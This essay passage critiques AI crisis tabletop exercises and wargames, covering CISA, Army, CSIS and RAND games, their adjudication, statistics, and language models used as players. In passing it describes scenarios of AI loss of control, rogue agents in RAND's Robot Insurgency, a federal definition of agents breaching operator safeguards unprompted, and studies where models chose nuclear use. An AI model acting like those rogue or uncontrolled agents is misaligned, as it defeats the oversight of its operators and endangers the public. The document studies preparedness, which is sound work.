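In *Adjudication*, Downes-Martin (2013) argues that the usual methods of adjudication become unreliable when a game explores a new problem with little experience or data to draw on. An adjudicator can estimate the result of a tank battle from earlier ones, but nobody has comparable data on what a state does when its rival is months away from superintelligence, so the adjudicator relies on opinion instead. Downes-Martin concludes that adjudicators in such games are dominant players, and that it is a mistake to treat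 them as impartial or to make the other players' decisions the game's main output.

The three facilitators of Intelligence Rising helped design the game, ruled on players' actions, supplied the study's evidence and wrote the study. They acknowledge that they push the story in particular directions and that they sometimes disagreed on important matters, such as how safe an advanced AI turned out to be. TIME reports that the team behind the game expects very powerful AI within a few years and considers it highly likely to be dangerous, and that the rules reflect this view.

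The AI Futures exercise has the same problem and another. It takes its pace of progress from *AI 2027*, but that scenario drew partly on earlier tabletop exercises, according to Lawfare's introduction to a podcast about it. If the game seems to confirm the scenario, one reason may be that earlier games helped shape it. One player also complained, in a comment on *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design*, that the results depended on how quickly the game master could make ad hoc rulings.

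The designers of Intelligence Rising reply that it is mainly a teaching tool. Gruetzemacher told TIME that he wanted players to leave with a more visceral sense of how fast things can go wrong. This defence is partly fair, since flight instructors also choose which emergencies their trainees face. But trainee pilots know that engine failures are rare, whereas players have no independent way to judge how likely the game's disasters are. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* also goes well beyond teaching by recommending, for example, that governments assess early whether they might need to nationalise AI companies.

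Avin and colleagues put more weight on the debrief. After each game, the facilitator reveals anything still secret, and players record their disagreements with how the facilitator resolved their actions. The designers consider this crucial for challenging the facilitator's biases, and it probably improves rulings in the next game. But it comes too late to affect the game just played, and it cannot always settle who is right. The facilitators of the 43 games report that players often resisted the idea that a single company could become rich enough to "capture the future". They think the players may have judged the market realistically, or may have struggled to imagine something so extreme.

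More detailed rules would leave less to the facilitator's discretion. *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design* makes this argument about The Endgame, in which around 40 players could attempt almost anything and had little idea what the game master would allow. The essay proposes limiting what players can do with resources such as talent, computing power and money. Rules also contain the designers' opinions, as the limit of two policy actions shows, but they apply to every team and players can read them beforehand. Rules are unlikely to replace judgement altogether. *Adjudication in Wargaming for Discovery* concludes that exploratory wargames will still require human adjudicators and that they should have better tools.

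The designers made AI advance faster than they expected to surprise players, and later found that the faster pace was closer to what happened. This is a good reason to take their technology tree seriously, but it is little evidence of whether their rulings on how Beijing or Congress would react were realistic.

Organisers could measure the adjudicator's influence with fairly little effort. They could write down all the moves from one turn, send them to five people with different views of AI, including some who doubt that it is especially dangerous, and ask each of them what happens next. If the five answers were similar, who ran the game would matter much less. The three facilitators would also like other teams to build their own games about the future of AI, so that everyone can compare the results.

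## Exercises run by agencies, legislators and AI companies

Almost everyone in these games plays somebody else, but agencies and companies also run exercises in which staff, such as security officers, play their own roles. These players know what their organisation can do in a week, and the host can turn the lessons into a procedure or a purchase without having to persuade another department. However, players in their own roles can't rehearse jobs that don't exist yet, and the host often has a stake in the result.

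### CISA's first AI incident exercise

In June 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) led the federal government's first tabletop exercise with private companies on AI security incidents. More than 50 experts spent four hours at a Microsoft building in Reston, Virginia, working through a cyber incident that involved an AI-enabled system. CyberScoop counted 15 companies. OpenAI, Microsoft and Nvidia took part, as did the FBI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and several foreign cyber agencies.

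The players mainly had to work out who should share what information with whom. Suppose a hospital's AI scheduling assistant starts leaking patient records. The hospital sees the leak, the developer sees some odd queries, a security firm has seen the same technique used at a bank, and the FBI knows the group behind it. They could stop the attack much faster by sharing what they know, but each has customers or an investigation to protect.

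CISA ran the exercise to help it write a playbook, then tested a draft in a second exercise with AI companies and infrastructure operators that were building AI into their operations. In January 2025 it published the AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook, which explains how companies can voluntarily share information about incidents. RAND's players ended their sessions by listing playbooks they wished existed, so CISA's series, which produced and tested one, is a clear advance.

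Outsiders can't tell how well the draft worked, though. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* offers the first scenario for download, but not the second scenario or any after-action report. The press release for the first exercise quotes representatives of ten participating companies, several of which sell security for AI systems. All of them praise the event without describing anything that went wrong.

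The first exercise treated AI as something an attacker might compromise. Newer government guidance also covers AI agents that cause problems without an attacker. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from NSA, CISA and NIST, the federal standards institute, sets out ten practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. The guidance calls these systems "super intelligence", but its definition of the term would fit many ordinary AI agents. It defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that breach its operator's rules or safeguards when neither the operator nor an adversary told it to. The practices include preparing staff to respond, preserving evidence and notifying the government and, like the playbook, are voluntary.

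CISA may also matter less in the next crisis than it did in 2024. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reports that the task force does not include CISA, and that experts think it could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without the agency. A playbook for sharing information depends heavily on people knowing whom to call, so if another body takes charge, some of the contacts that companies made in Reston will be the wrong ones.

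### The Army and defence at machine speed

On 27 April 2026 the US Army brought 14 senior cybersecurity executives to the Pentagon for a half-day tabletop exercise on AI and cyber defence. They came from companies such as Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, helped design and moderate the session. According to the U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026), this was the Army's second AI exercise. The first, in September 2025, gathered about 15 chief executives and launched a programme to bring AI into budgeting, supply chains and front-line units.

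In the second scenario, set in 2027, a crisis in the Indo-Pacific has grown into a cyber war against American military networks. The adversary's AI attacks repeatedly, adapting to each defence faster than people can respond. Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry* describes the format as a seminar. Each executive suggested how to handle the attack, and officers and officials then asked questions. Nobody simulated the attack step by step, so the Army could not learn whether any of the suggestions would have stopped it.

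Army officials argued afterwards that defenders can no longer rely on human speed. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads Army Cyber Command, said telling somebody to "patch faster" is "just unrealistic". The officials may well be right, but the scenario assumed this from the start. The Army could get much better evidence by timing its own staff against an attacking agent on a test network.

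The discussion of autonomy was more useful. The Army already uses AI to detect intrusions, and its officials want agents that can also stop them. Eubank said the biggest lesson for Army Cyber Command was that it has to decide how much risk to accept from agents. He wants a "risk acceptance continuum", a policy on how much an agent may do without approval as the danger grows. In peacetime, for example, an agent might report a suspicious server and wait for an officer. In wartime it might disconnect the server immediately, although a false alarm would then disrupt ammunition orders if the server handled them.

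Someone also has to decide when the wartime rules apply, and the European officials in the FlowGPT sessions could not agree on a similar threshold. An agent with wartime permissions could do a great deal of damage by mistake, so the Army would need a good way to revoke those permissions.

Brandon Pugh, the principal cyber adviser to the Secretary of the Army, asked the executives for existing tools so that the Army, the exercise's host, would not have to develop new ones. The Army planned to pilot promising tools within 30 to 90 days and to test some with two cyber defence units. It can quickly learn what is for sale by inviting the sellers, but they are a poor guide to what it needs. A pilot on a working network would be a much better test of a tool than its maker's recommendation.

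Eubank wrote down 19 lessons, and none was a product, which suggests the session was more than a sales meeting. But the executives also had a commercial interest in policy, because giving AI agents more freedom would enlarge the market for them. Both published accounts rely on what Army officials chose to disclose, and neither lists the 19 lessons.

### Members of Congress against an AI opponent

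On 21 July 2026 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran a game for members and staff of the House committees on homeland security and on China. Participants included the Republicans Eli Crane, Michael Guest and Michael McCaul and the Democrats Shri Thanedar and Pablo José Hernández, according to Defense One's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (2026).

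According to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *House Homeland, China Select Members Participate in War Game Exercise* (2026), the House members played US officials and policy advisers, so they were practicing the executive branch's job. In a game about their own legislative work, they might have had to pass emergency funding in two days, or decide what to demand from a president who was keeping the details secret.

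In the scenario, China holds a huge military exercise around Taiwan in the summer of 2027, which effectively quarantines the island. American intelligence suspects that Chinese hackers are targeting the ports, railways and airports that US forces would need to deploy. The committees wanted to know what would happen if China had AI on the level of Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities.

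CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes an exercise in which an AI agent of the same name played Beijing. The agent's designers trained it on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. Each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten targets. Five were traditional, such as ports and freight rail, and five involved AI or the data and credentials around it, such as logistics software. A side won a target if it had three more tokens there than its opponent.

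In the first move, the American team spread its defences, and the agent concentrated on West Coast ports, disrupting them for about three to five days while trains and planes kept running. The team then protected the main transport hubs but left important commercial services exposed. The agent attacked the ports again, along with the software and IT companies that connect shippers with their government customers. In the third move, it attacked undefended AI logistics software and corrupted the information used to schedule cargo.

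CSIS emphasises that the agent adapted, shifting to targets the Americans had left underprotected. The rules explain much of this. CSIS doesn't give the number of tokens, but suppose each side has 20 and the attacker sees the defence before choosing. If the defenders put two tokens on each of the ten targets, the attacker needs five to win one and can take four. If they put five tokens on each of four targets, the attacker can take the other six with three tokens apiece. The defenders lose something whatever they do. It was therefore more useful for the members to consider which losses the country could bear, and a three-day delay at the ports is a good place to start.

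CSIS also says the game showed how well a trained agent can mimic Beijing. Its evidence is that the agent's moves resembled real Chinese operations, such as those of Volt Typhoon, a state-backed group that has hidden in American infrastructure for years. But an agent trained on past operations will repeat them. CSIS could test the claim by leaving the most recent year of operations out of the training data and checking whether the agent predicts that year's operations.

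An AI opponent is still a promising idea, because it can play the same crisis hundreds of times and human experts can't. CSIS recommends that Congress fund more of these games and work with think tanks like CSIS to test draft bills against a hostile AI agent. CSIS has an obvious interest in that advice, but testing a bill would bring legislators back to their own work and let them see whether a provision helps before they vote on it.

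Reporters had to leave before play began, so the only account of the three moves comes from CSIS. McCaul told the press afterwards that Taiwan was ill-prepared and that the United States should explore including cyber weapons in its foreign military sales. The published accounts do not show whether the other players agreed.

### Faster attacks and faster progress

The Army's session would hardly change if ten thousand skilled human hackers replaced the AI attacker, and neither would most of the congressional game. Both test whether existing institutions can do a familiar job much faster, as RAND's Cyber Surprise largely does. That question is important, but it covers only part of what rapid AI progress could bring.

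The substitution makes no sense for a crisis about general progress, such as a company that may have built AGI or lost control of a model, because even a large number of hackers would not raise the same questions about what the system can do, what it will do next and who may order the company to stop. It is also less clear who would be responsible for handling such a crisis, which may be one reason organisations that rehearse their own work have mostly practised for attacks.

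The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, ran a simulation on 8 April 2025. The institute's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes how participants received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a frontier AI company. They then saw signs of foreign interference and weaknesses in infrastructure, and learned that China might have discovered AGI. Some participants played American bodies such as the CIA and the State Department, and others played foreign governments, including China's.

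The simulation took place alongside a Johns Hopkins University symposium in Washington that drew people from government, industry, universities and think tanks. The institute does not list the players or say how many there were, so it is unclear whether any serving official took part. The one participant it quotes, Peter Huang, said "There is nothing in place—no plan, no manual" for such events, and doubted that anyone could write a plan that covered them all.

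The institute concludes that current models of crisis response may not be equipped for the speed and ambiguity of AI-driven threats. This is plausible and suitably cautious, but the participants had just studied the institute's research on AI risks. The institute also reports none of the decisions they reached, so readers can't check how any team performed.

### When companies plan for the government

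In October, Curi (2026) reported for Axios in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that top executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies were privately gaming out the public and political backlash to an AI catastrophe. The executives thought the most likely cause was a cyberattack that cut off financial services, the internet, or even power and water. Many industry insiders told Curi they expected a major event within six to twelve months.

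Curi attributes most of this to unnamed people. OpenAI said on the record that its teams work through a range of scenarios in preparedness exercises, and that it does not treat them as inevitable. It did not specifically confirm that it rehearses a political revolt, and Anthropic declined to comment. No company has published a scenario, a list of players or a result, so it is unclear whether these are structured exercises or executives discussing their fears.

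According to Curi, the planners assumed that Democrats would gain power after the November midterm elections and would move quickly to shut AI down. They also expected Congress to struggle because many members might not understand the technology, a slowdown could hurt an economy that depends on building AI infrastructure, and nobody could recall the open-weight models already in circulation. The companies' preparations focused mainly on educating members of Congress. Executives knew regulation could not pass at the time, but they wanted to shape the laws that politicians would turn to after a disaster.

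Companies are mostly a source of help in exercises run by governments, because they have the records, the experts and often the ability to shut a model down. In an exercise run by a company, the government's response becomes part of the crisis. If ministers took a model offline for a month and the attacks stopped, they would count that as a success, but the company would lose a month's revenue and might lose its customers for good. The company would therefore want to rehearse how to avoid the order, or at least narrow it.

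This kind of planning can be benign, since legislators who understand AI will probably write better emergency laws, and many of the people who can explain it work for AI companies. But these companies are also likely to give the fullest explanations of the measures they find acceptable. Curi notes that a proposal to require a "kill switch" on advanced AI has support from both parties and some of the industry, while experts question whether switching off all AI systems is feasible. A member of Congress would need advice from outside the industry to judge that proposal.

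The companies' planning also exposes a weakness in CISA's playbook, which relies on companies to volunteer information. That is easy in an exercise, where nobody has been hurt. After a real disaster, a company's engineers might want to send the government their records at once, while its lawyers might worry that the records would be used in a hearing on whether to ban the product. OpenAI took part in both the CISA and the Army exercises, so it has had a chance to see how agencies think about a crisis, but Curi's report does not indicate that the agencies have seen the companies' plans.

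CISA could run an exercise to test whether companies would keep sharing information once Congress started investigating. It could invite the companies' lawyers and lobbyists as well as their engineers. Halfway through, a mock congressional committee would announce an investigation and demand the records. The organisers could then count how many companies were still sharing information an hour later.

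## What can be inferred from how groups play

Suppose CISA ran that exercise with ten companies, and eight of them stopped sharing records once the mock committee demanded them. The agency would learn that its playbook can break down under political pressure, which is a good reason to revise it. But it couldn't conclude that eight in ten companies would behave this way after a real disaster, because the companies would have volunteered, their lawyers would know that the committee had no power over them, and somebody at CISA would have decided how frightening to make the exercise.

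### What one game can establish

One game is enough to disprove a general claim. Senior officials in the FlowGPT sessions spent valuable time arguing about whether they were in an AI emergency, which is evidence against the claim that experienced ministers would recognise one at once. The sessions show that this problem can arise once criminals have the kind of tool in the scenario, but whether they will have it is a question about technology that the players had no means of answering.

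A game can also show that the players had no answer to a question, such as which infrastructure to disconnect first in Robot Insurgency. This is better evidence about those players than about the government, which may have other experts who know the answer.

The most reliable findings are about plans with a logical flaw. For example, a response that depends on telephoning every robot manufacturer cannot work if rogue agents control the telephone network. Readers can check this by reasoning, so it doesn't matter how many groups noticed it or whether the players were officials or students.

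Games are no guide to how likely their scenarios are, because the designers choose the story in advance. They are also a poor guide to which policy is best, because the second turn is the same whatever the players recommend, so nobody sees the policy succeed or fail. Smith and colleagues hope to judge which policy is best once they have enough runs of a scenario, but more runs of the same script would mainly show how popular each policy is.

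The players' choices are clearly some evidence of what a real cabinet would do, especially when the players have held similar jobs, but it is harder to say how strong that evidence is. Its strength depends first on how many groups played.

### How far four groups go

All four Robot Insurgency groups wanted to shut down the affected machines. If a share *p* of all comparable groups would want this, the chance that four groups picked at random all want it is *p*⁴. This chance is 5 per cent when *p* is 0.05^(1/4), or about 0.47, and smaller when *p* is lower. The one-sided 95 per cent lower bound on the share is therefore about 47 per cent.

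| Groups that played, all doing the same thing | Lower bound on the share of comparable groups that would do it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 37% |
| 4 | 47% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |

When four groups all do the same thing, slightly more than half of all groups might therefore still do something else. For the three European sessions the bound is 37 per cent, and even something that all ten Viral Uplift groups did might be absent from a quarter of similar groups. Only one Robot Insurgency group consisted entirely of current or former officials (earlier table of participants). For such groups the bound is 5 per cent, so the single result provides almost no information.

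A programme with 50 players in four groups provides at most four independent observations, because players hear each other's arguments and one persuasive general can change the minds of a dozen colleagues. Player-hours measure how much work went into a programme, but they are a poor guide to how far its results generalise.

Even these modest bounds assume that the groups were a random sample of all the groups of interest, but RAND filled its groups by invitation and recommendation. The groups also shared a script and a team of organisers, so they were not fully independent. If four groups provided only as much information as two independent ones, the bound would fall from 47 to 22 per cent.

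The calculation also assumes that the analysts chose the question before the game, but RAND's analysts looked through their notes afterwards for whatever had come up. Suppose there are 40 things a group might raise, and each group has a 40 per cent chance of raising each one. On average, about one of the 40 will come up in all four groups by chance, even though most groups would not mention it. A report that lists the unanimous points will include that one alongside the points that nearly every group would raise.

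The phrase "participants in all exercises" adds less support to RAND's findings than it appears to, but that doesn't make the findings wrong. Most of them are sensible, and some would be worth acting on even if only one player had suggested them.

### Games run as experiments

Organisers can rarely sample officials at random, but they can randomly assign those who attend to different versions of a game. If behaviour then differs between versions, the cause is either the version or chance, and a statistician can calculate how likely chance alone would be to produce such a difference.

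*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) compared 115 teams, with 580 players in total. Each team acted as the cabinet of an invented nuclear state whose neighbour had seized a disputed region. Some teams had a cyber weapon that could disable the neighbour's nuclear command system. Others learned that the neighbour had such a weapon against them, and the remaining teams were in both situations or neither. As in RAND's exercises, nobody played the enemy, and the second scenario did not depend on what teams did in the first. Schneider and colleagues chose this format to make the teams directly comparable.

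In the second and more violent scenario, none of the teams without the cyber weapon used nuclear weapons. Of the teams that had it, 21 per cent did so if their own system was safe and 11 per cent if it was vulnerable too. Many scholars had expected the vulnerable teams to be the dangerous ones, since a state that fears losing control of its nuclear weapons might use them early. If the 115 teams were spread evenly across the versions of the game, about nine used nuclear weapons. Had the cyber weapon made no difference, each of the nine would have had a roughly even chance of having it, and the chance that all nine did would have been less than one in 500.

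Other differences were less clear. In the first scenario, 41 per cent of the teams with only the weapon put their nuclear forces on alert, compared with 28 per cent of those with neither the weapon nor the vulnerability. With about 29 teams in each version, the gap is about four teams, which could easily be due to chance. An experiment of this size can detect large effects but will miss many moderate ones.

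Random assignment does not make the players representative. In this game 71 per cent were American, 27 per cent had government experience and about 15 per cent were cyber experts. Schneider and colleagues left the question of whether experts behave differently from everyone else to future research. The answer matters for AI exercises because, if analysts and cabinet secretaries play alike, RAND can learn about cabinet secretaries by watching analysts.

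The obvious test is to give both kinds of player the same game. The designers of SIGNAL, a board game about nuclear crises, did this in December 2018, according to a talk at Connections UK, a conference for professional wargamers. Students, academics and professionals played 15 games at Berkeley, and two days later members of a nuclear-policy network played 17. The organisers randomly assigned players to a version of the game and to opponents, and let everybody practise before recording anything.

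An older comparison shows why the game has to stay the same across groups. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) recounts that when two RAND divisions ran rival Cold War games in the 1950s, the mathematicians were quick to use nuclear weapons and the social scientists held back. It identifies realism as the key difference between the games. But the games differed in both rules and players, so the comparison can't rule out that the players caused the difference in behavior.

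### From the script to the list of findings

The experiments help in judging how much the main features of RAND's format could distort its results. One feature is the script, which players have to accept. Schneider and colleagues made their cyber weapon far more effective than a real one would probably be, reasoning that if players ignored even this weapon, they would surely ignore a weaker one. An extreme scenario is thus most informative when it has little effect. Robot Insurgency is also extreme, and its players struggled. If they had coped well, one could have been fairly confident that a government would cope with a milder attack, such as one that compromised ten factories. Their difficulties do not show that it would struggle with such an attack.

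Players do not always accept the limits a scenario sets. Just over 30 per cent of the teams without the cyber weapon still included it in their second response plan, and many made it central to the plan. They evidently believed that a state like theirs would have one. RAND's players may likewise have assumed powers that the government lacks, or overlooked powers that it has.

RAND's invitations favoured people who worked on AI or had shown an interest in it. Smith and colleagues defend the mix of technical and non-technical policymakers by arguing that a similar mix might make policy in a real crisis. This is a fair defence of the participants' mix of expertise, but it does not address their prior interest in AI. Somebody who gives up an afternoon to discuss rogue AI probably takes the idea more seriously than the average cabinet secretary. A real committee might be more likely than a group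 of volunteers to spend its first hour on whether the intelligence agencies had made a mistake. RAND could publish how many people declined and what posts they held, which would at least indicate how unusual the volunteers were.

The players also had nothing at stake. A player who isolates a data centre that turns out to be running a hospital does not lose their job. It is unclear whether this makes players more or less cautious. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, argue that games give players a strong and unrealistic bias toward action, because people who come to play want to do something. Yet in Schneider and colleagues' second scenario, which involved an ongoing invasion and a nuclear threat, only 9 per cent of teams used nuclear weapons. One player who wanted to use them reported being "overruled and impeached as head of executive".

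That anecdote supports the best defence of low-stakes games, which is that the alternatives are worse. *Wargaming for International Relations Research* (Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider, 2022) stresses that games come closer than other methods to the conditions in which people make such decisions. A survey would have recorded that player's wish to launch but missed the impeachment. Games are therefore better evidence of how a group argues than of how much risk it would really accept.

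The facilitator also influences the results. A follow-up question about shutdowns can easily turn a passing remark into ten minutes of discussion and a line in the report. The same concern arose in the free-play games, where designers decide what happens. Schneider and colleagues reduced the problem by having each team write its own response plan and choose from sixteen listed actions. RAND could rotate facilitators and give them fixed questions, though this would make the conversation somewhat worse.

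RAND's analysts then have to decide which parts of the conversation count as key issues, because two hours of talk contains hundreds of points. But their categories are based on the assumption that the answer to a crisis is some mixture of analysis, capabilities and plans. If a group mostly showed that its members distrusted each other, it is unclear how the analysts would categorize that.

Finally, making small changes to the scenario between runs is good practice in an exploratory exercise, but it is a problem if somebody later counts how many groups raised a subject. If the first group argues about shutdowns, the designers may well give the second group a clearer choice about shutdowns, and then record that both groups raised the subject. Smith and colleagues say that they changed the scenario but not how, so readers cannot tell which of the unanimous findings the changes affected.

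### Donors and reviewers

Several donors who funded Robot Insurgency also fund work on catastrophic AI risk. RAND states that donors do not influence findings, and it points to its quality checks and conflict-of-interest rules. Two RAND colleagues, Mike Decker and Emily Yoder, reviewed the report.

There is no good reason to doubt the statement about donors, but it covers only what researchers conclude, and donors mostly influence which questions get funded. People who fear loss of control will pay for exercises about it, but far fewer people would pay to have sixteen former officials spend an afternoon on an AI boom that fizzles out. Even if every report were honest, the collection as a whole would still make disaster look like the natural subject of AI policy.

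This kind of selection has little effect on the findings within a scenario. A plan that relies on a compromised telephone network fails regardless of who funded the exercise. The selection is a bigger problem when a government uses published games as a whole to decide how much attention to give AI compared with, for example, an earthquake.

Peer reviewers can notice when a conclusion goes beyond the evidence, which may be partly why the report counts some of its groups carefully, but they cannot make 50 invited players representative. Both reviewers were colleagues, so it would also have been useful to add an outsider who thinks the whole format is misguided.

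### Language models as players

Most of these problems would be smaller if it were easy to assemble many groups, which is a large part of why language models are appealing as substitute players. *Shall We Play a Game?* (Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) reports that armed forces have already begun to use language models in open-ended wargames.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct comparison with people. In the study, 214 national security experts in 48 teams, and three OpenAI models simulating such teams, responded to a crisis scenario near Taiwan. In the first half, teams set the rules for a new AI-enabled weapon. The researchers randomly varied the weapon's accuracy and its crew's training, but neither detectably affected the experts' choices. In the second half, the weapon had killed Chinese militia members by mistake, and the experts'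 choices did depend on whether China then wanted to escalate.

The models' choices broadly resembled the experts'. Out of 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the experts did, GPT-4 matched them on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. But the simulated players hardly ever disagreed with each other, which Lamparth and colleagues call "farcical harmony". Describing all the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire on Chinese vessels when the researchers added the president's priorities, even though these included avoiding escalation.

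These models are now very old. Current ones would surely argue better, but they would not necessarily behave more like people. The oldest of the three matched the experts on the most actions, and a better model could be worse at imitating a tired cabinet because it reasons more carefully than the cabinet would.

Model behaviour also depends heavily on the set-up. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three frontier models play nuclear crises against each other, and they used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. When League and Dawson ran a crisis between two nuclear states that could set their own aims, the models ended it without nuclear war, even after one side received extra nuclear weapons. The models started a nuclear war only when that side had an explicit goal of settling the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson played just a few games of each version,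 and they say they cannot tell which of the differences from Payne's set-up mattered.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) repeats its questions with the answers in random order and with different framing sentences, because earlier studies found that such changes can alter a model's choice. A more basic check is whether the model can follow the game. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a study of simulated AI development races, tested this with a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The model recalled the rules almost perfectly but often got the state of the race wrong. Showing it a correct calculation raised its accuracy from 52 to 76 per cent. A designer who tested only its recall of the rules could have mistaken its errors for strategy.

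Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, object to the whole approach, arguing that wargames exist to study human judgement and that games between models yield data about models. This fits the earlier calculation, since a thousand runs would give a very narrow range for what one model does under one set of instructions but would not narrow the range for cabinets. To connect the two, researchers would have to show that the model predicts how people play in games it has not seen, which requires games with people.

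The objection is weaker when the model plays the opponent. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a game that George Mason University's National Security Institute held in November 2025. Fifteen defence attachés and military representatives from twelve NATO countries played against ChatGPT 4.0, which played Russia. In the scenario, a Russian drilling platform had anchored in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard. When Norway tried to board the platform, the model blocked the approach with armed coast guard ships, protested to the UN, banned exports of Arctic crude oil and released staged footage of the boarding. The allies then split over whether to keep pressuring Russia.

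The attachés and four outside experts on Russia found this recognisable but too rational. The model never made a nuclear threat or did anything out of proportion. Wolfe points out that the instructions penalised escalation, so some of this restraint came from the designers. The model also made factual mistakes. It offered Poland better terms on liquefied gas that Russia does not sell to Poland, and the Latvian attaché noticed that the treaty it cited for a "safety zone" does not provide for one.

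Wolfe acknowledges that such an opponent's accuracy is inherently hard to validate, since the judges can only compare it with their own idea of Russia. An inaccurate opponent can still be useful in training, because the allies discovered a real disagreement among themselves. RAND could have a model play Beijing between turns 1 and 2 to see whether the players' plans still worked after an unexpected reply, though it would learn very little about China.

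### What never occurs to anyone

An old argument for wargames is that another player may do something a strategist would never have thought of. The economist Thomas Schelling wrote in 1987 that even the most rigorous and imaginative person cannot "draw up a list of things that would never occur to him". According to Conversable Economist (2020), a blog that discusses the passage, Schelling was explaining why strategists should play through a situation and talk about it afterwards.

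The game's designers in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* were surprised by how confident players were in the cyber weapon and how relaxed they were about their own vulnerability. The designers could learn this partly because teams described their plans in their own words as well as ticking actions on a list. A form with only the sixteen actions would have been limited to ideas the designers already had.

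In a crisis-meeting exercise, players can surprise the organisers, but the enemy does only what the organisers thought of beforehand. For example, the rogue agents in Robot Insurgency never pretend to surrender or offer one country a deal against another, because nobody wrote those moves into the script.

Schelling's point also applies to the players' lists of what they need. Only one of the four groups thought of secure communications. If one in four comparable groups would think of it, the chance that all four would miss it was 32 per cent (0.75⁴), and RAND would then have published a list without it. Ten runs would cut this risk to about 6 per cent. More runs with similar people would not reveal a need they all overlook, which is a good reason to invite telephone engineers and hospital managers instead of a fifth group of national security analysts.

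### A better study

RAND could turn its planned reruns of Robot Insurgency into an experiment by randomly assigning groups to versions with or without a fast attribution tool. If 40 per cent of groups would agree on a response within an hour without the tool and 80 per cent would with it, then by a standard calculation RAND would need about 23 groups per version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. That is 46 groups in total, or roughly 600 people at RAND's usual group size.

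This seems feasible, since the 52 runs that RAND had spread over nine scenarios by October 2025 would have been enough if they had all used this scenario. Smaller teams would reduce the number of participants needed. Lamparth and colleagues divided 214 experts into 48 teams, although a team of four or five cannot represent every department.

The researchers should freeze the script after a few trial runs and write down beforehand what they will count, because "the group agreed" might mean that the facilitator read out one recommendation and nobody objected. Two people who do not know which version a group played could then code the transcripts separately, and the report would include how often they disagreed. The researchers would also have to record whether the response suited the real culprit, because a tool that helps a committee agree quickly on the wrong target is worse than having no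 tool.

Publication is the hardest part, because serving officials speak more freely when nobody will quote them. Schneider and colleagues put their replication files online, and the Hoover Institution's *Shall We Play a Game?* (2023) describes plans for an open archive of wargames. For games with serving officials, organisers could publish the full script, the facilitator's questions and the coded results, and let outside researchers read the transcripts in confidence. A sceptic could then review the same two-hour discussion and identify different key issues.

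## Whether the reported gaps exist in law and government plans

Players in many of these exercises concluded that a government could not do something it urgently needed to do. Outsiders can check many of these conclusions because laws, executive orders and some emergency plans are public.

When a player says "we can't do that", it may be true that no law allows it, and the government then needs legislation. A law may also allow it without anybody in the room knowing, and then a one-page briefing would be enough. Or the power may be well known, but the agency that holds it has too few staff or has never worked out how to use it. Accounts of the exercises rarely separate these cases. RAND's reports, for example, sort findings into key issues, capabilities and playbooks, with no category for missing legal authority.

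### Declaring a crisis

The US government has plenty of ways to declare an emergency. The President can declare a national emergency under a 1976 law that does not define the term, and the health secretary can declare a public health emergency over either a natural or an engineered virus.

The Homeland Security Act also gives the government a more specific power for cyberattacks. In *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) describe the Act's provisions on a "significant incident", meaning one likely to cause demonstrable harm to interests such as national security, the economy, or public health and safety. The government can act beforehand if such an incident is likely to occur imminently. CISA can then draw on a Cyber Response and Recovery Fund to help public bodies and companies analyse malware, hunt for intruders and protect their networks. Ball and Frazier assign the decision to CISA's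 director, but the Act reserves the formal declaration for the Secretary of Homeland Security.

The opening attack in Robot Insurgency would easily meet this definition. A player who knew the Act could have suggested using the fund in turn 1, before anyone knew who was responsible. RAND does not list Homeland Security among the departments it recruited from, so nobody in the room may have known about this power.

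But the definition would not have settled the European officials' argument about when attacks become a national crisis, because "demonstrable harm" to the economy could describe one bad ransomware attack or a month of them. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND study (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), finds no clear threshold for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Experts also do not agree on which abilities could lead to a loss of control or which warning signs to look for. American officials therefore have the power to declare a crisis but no agreed procedure for deciding when to use it.

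Plans written for cyberattacks may also be poorly suited to some AI crises. The Strategist's *China has an AI crisis plan. Australia should, too* (2026) points out that Australia defines a cyber incident as one that affects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of systems or data. An AI model could coach somebody through making a biological weapon without anyone breaking into a system. Officials who treated this as a cyber incident might put the wrong minister in charge and bring in the wrong experts.

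In Britain, a member of Parliament asked in February 2026 whether the next National Risk Register, which informs emergency planning, would include loss of control. The Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, did not commit to this. He replied that the science department's separate AI risk register includes loss of control, and that the 2025 National Risk Register refers to AI as a chronic risk. That category is for medium- and long-term challenges, so it is a poor fit for something that could spread around the world in a week.

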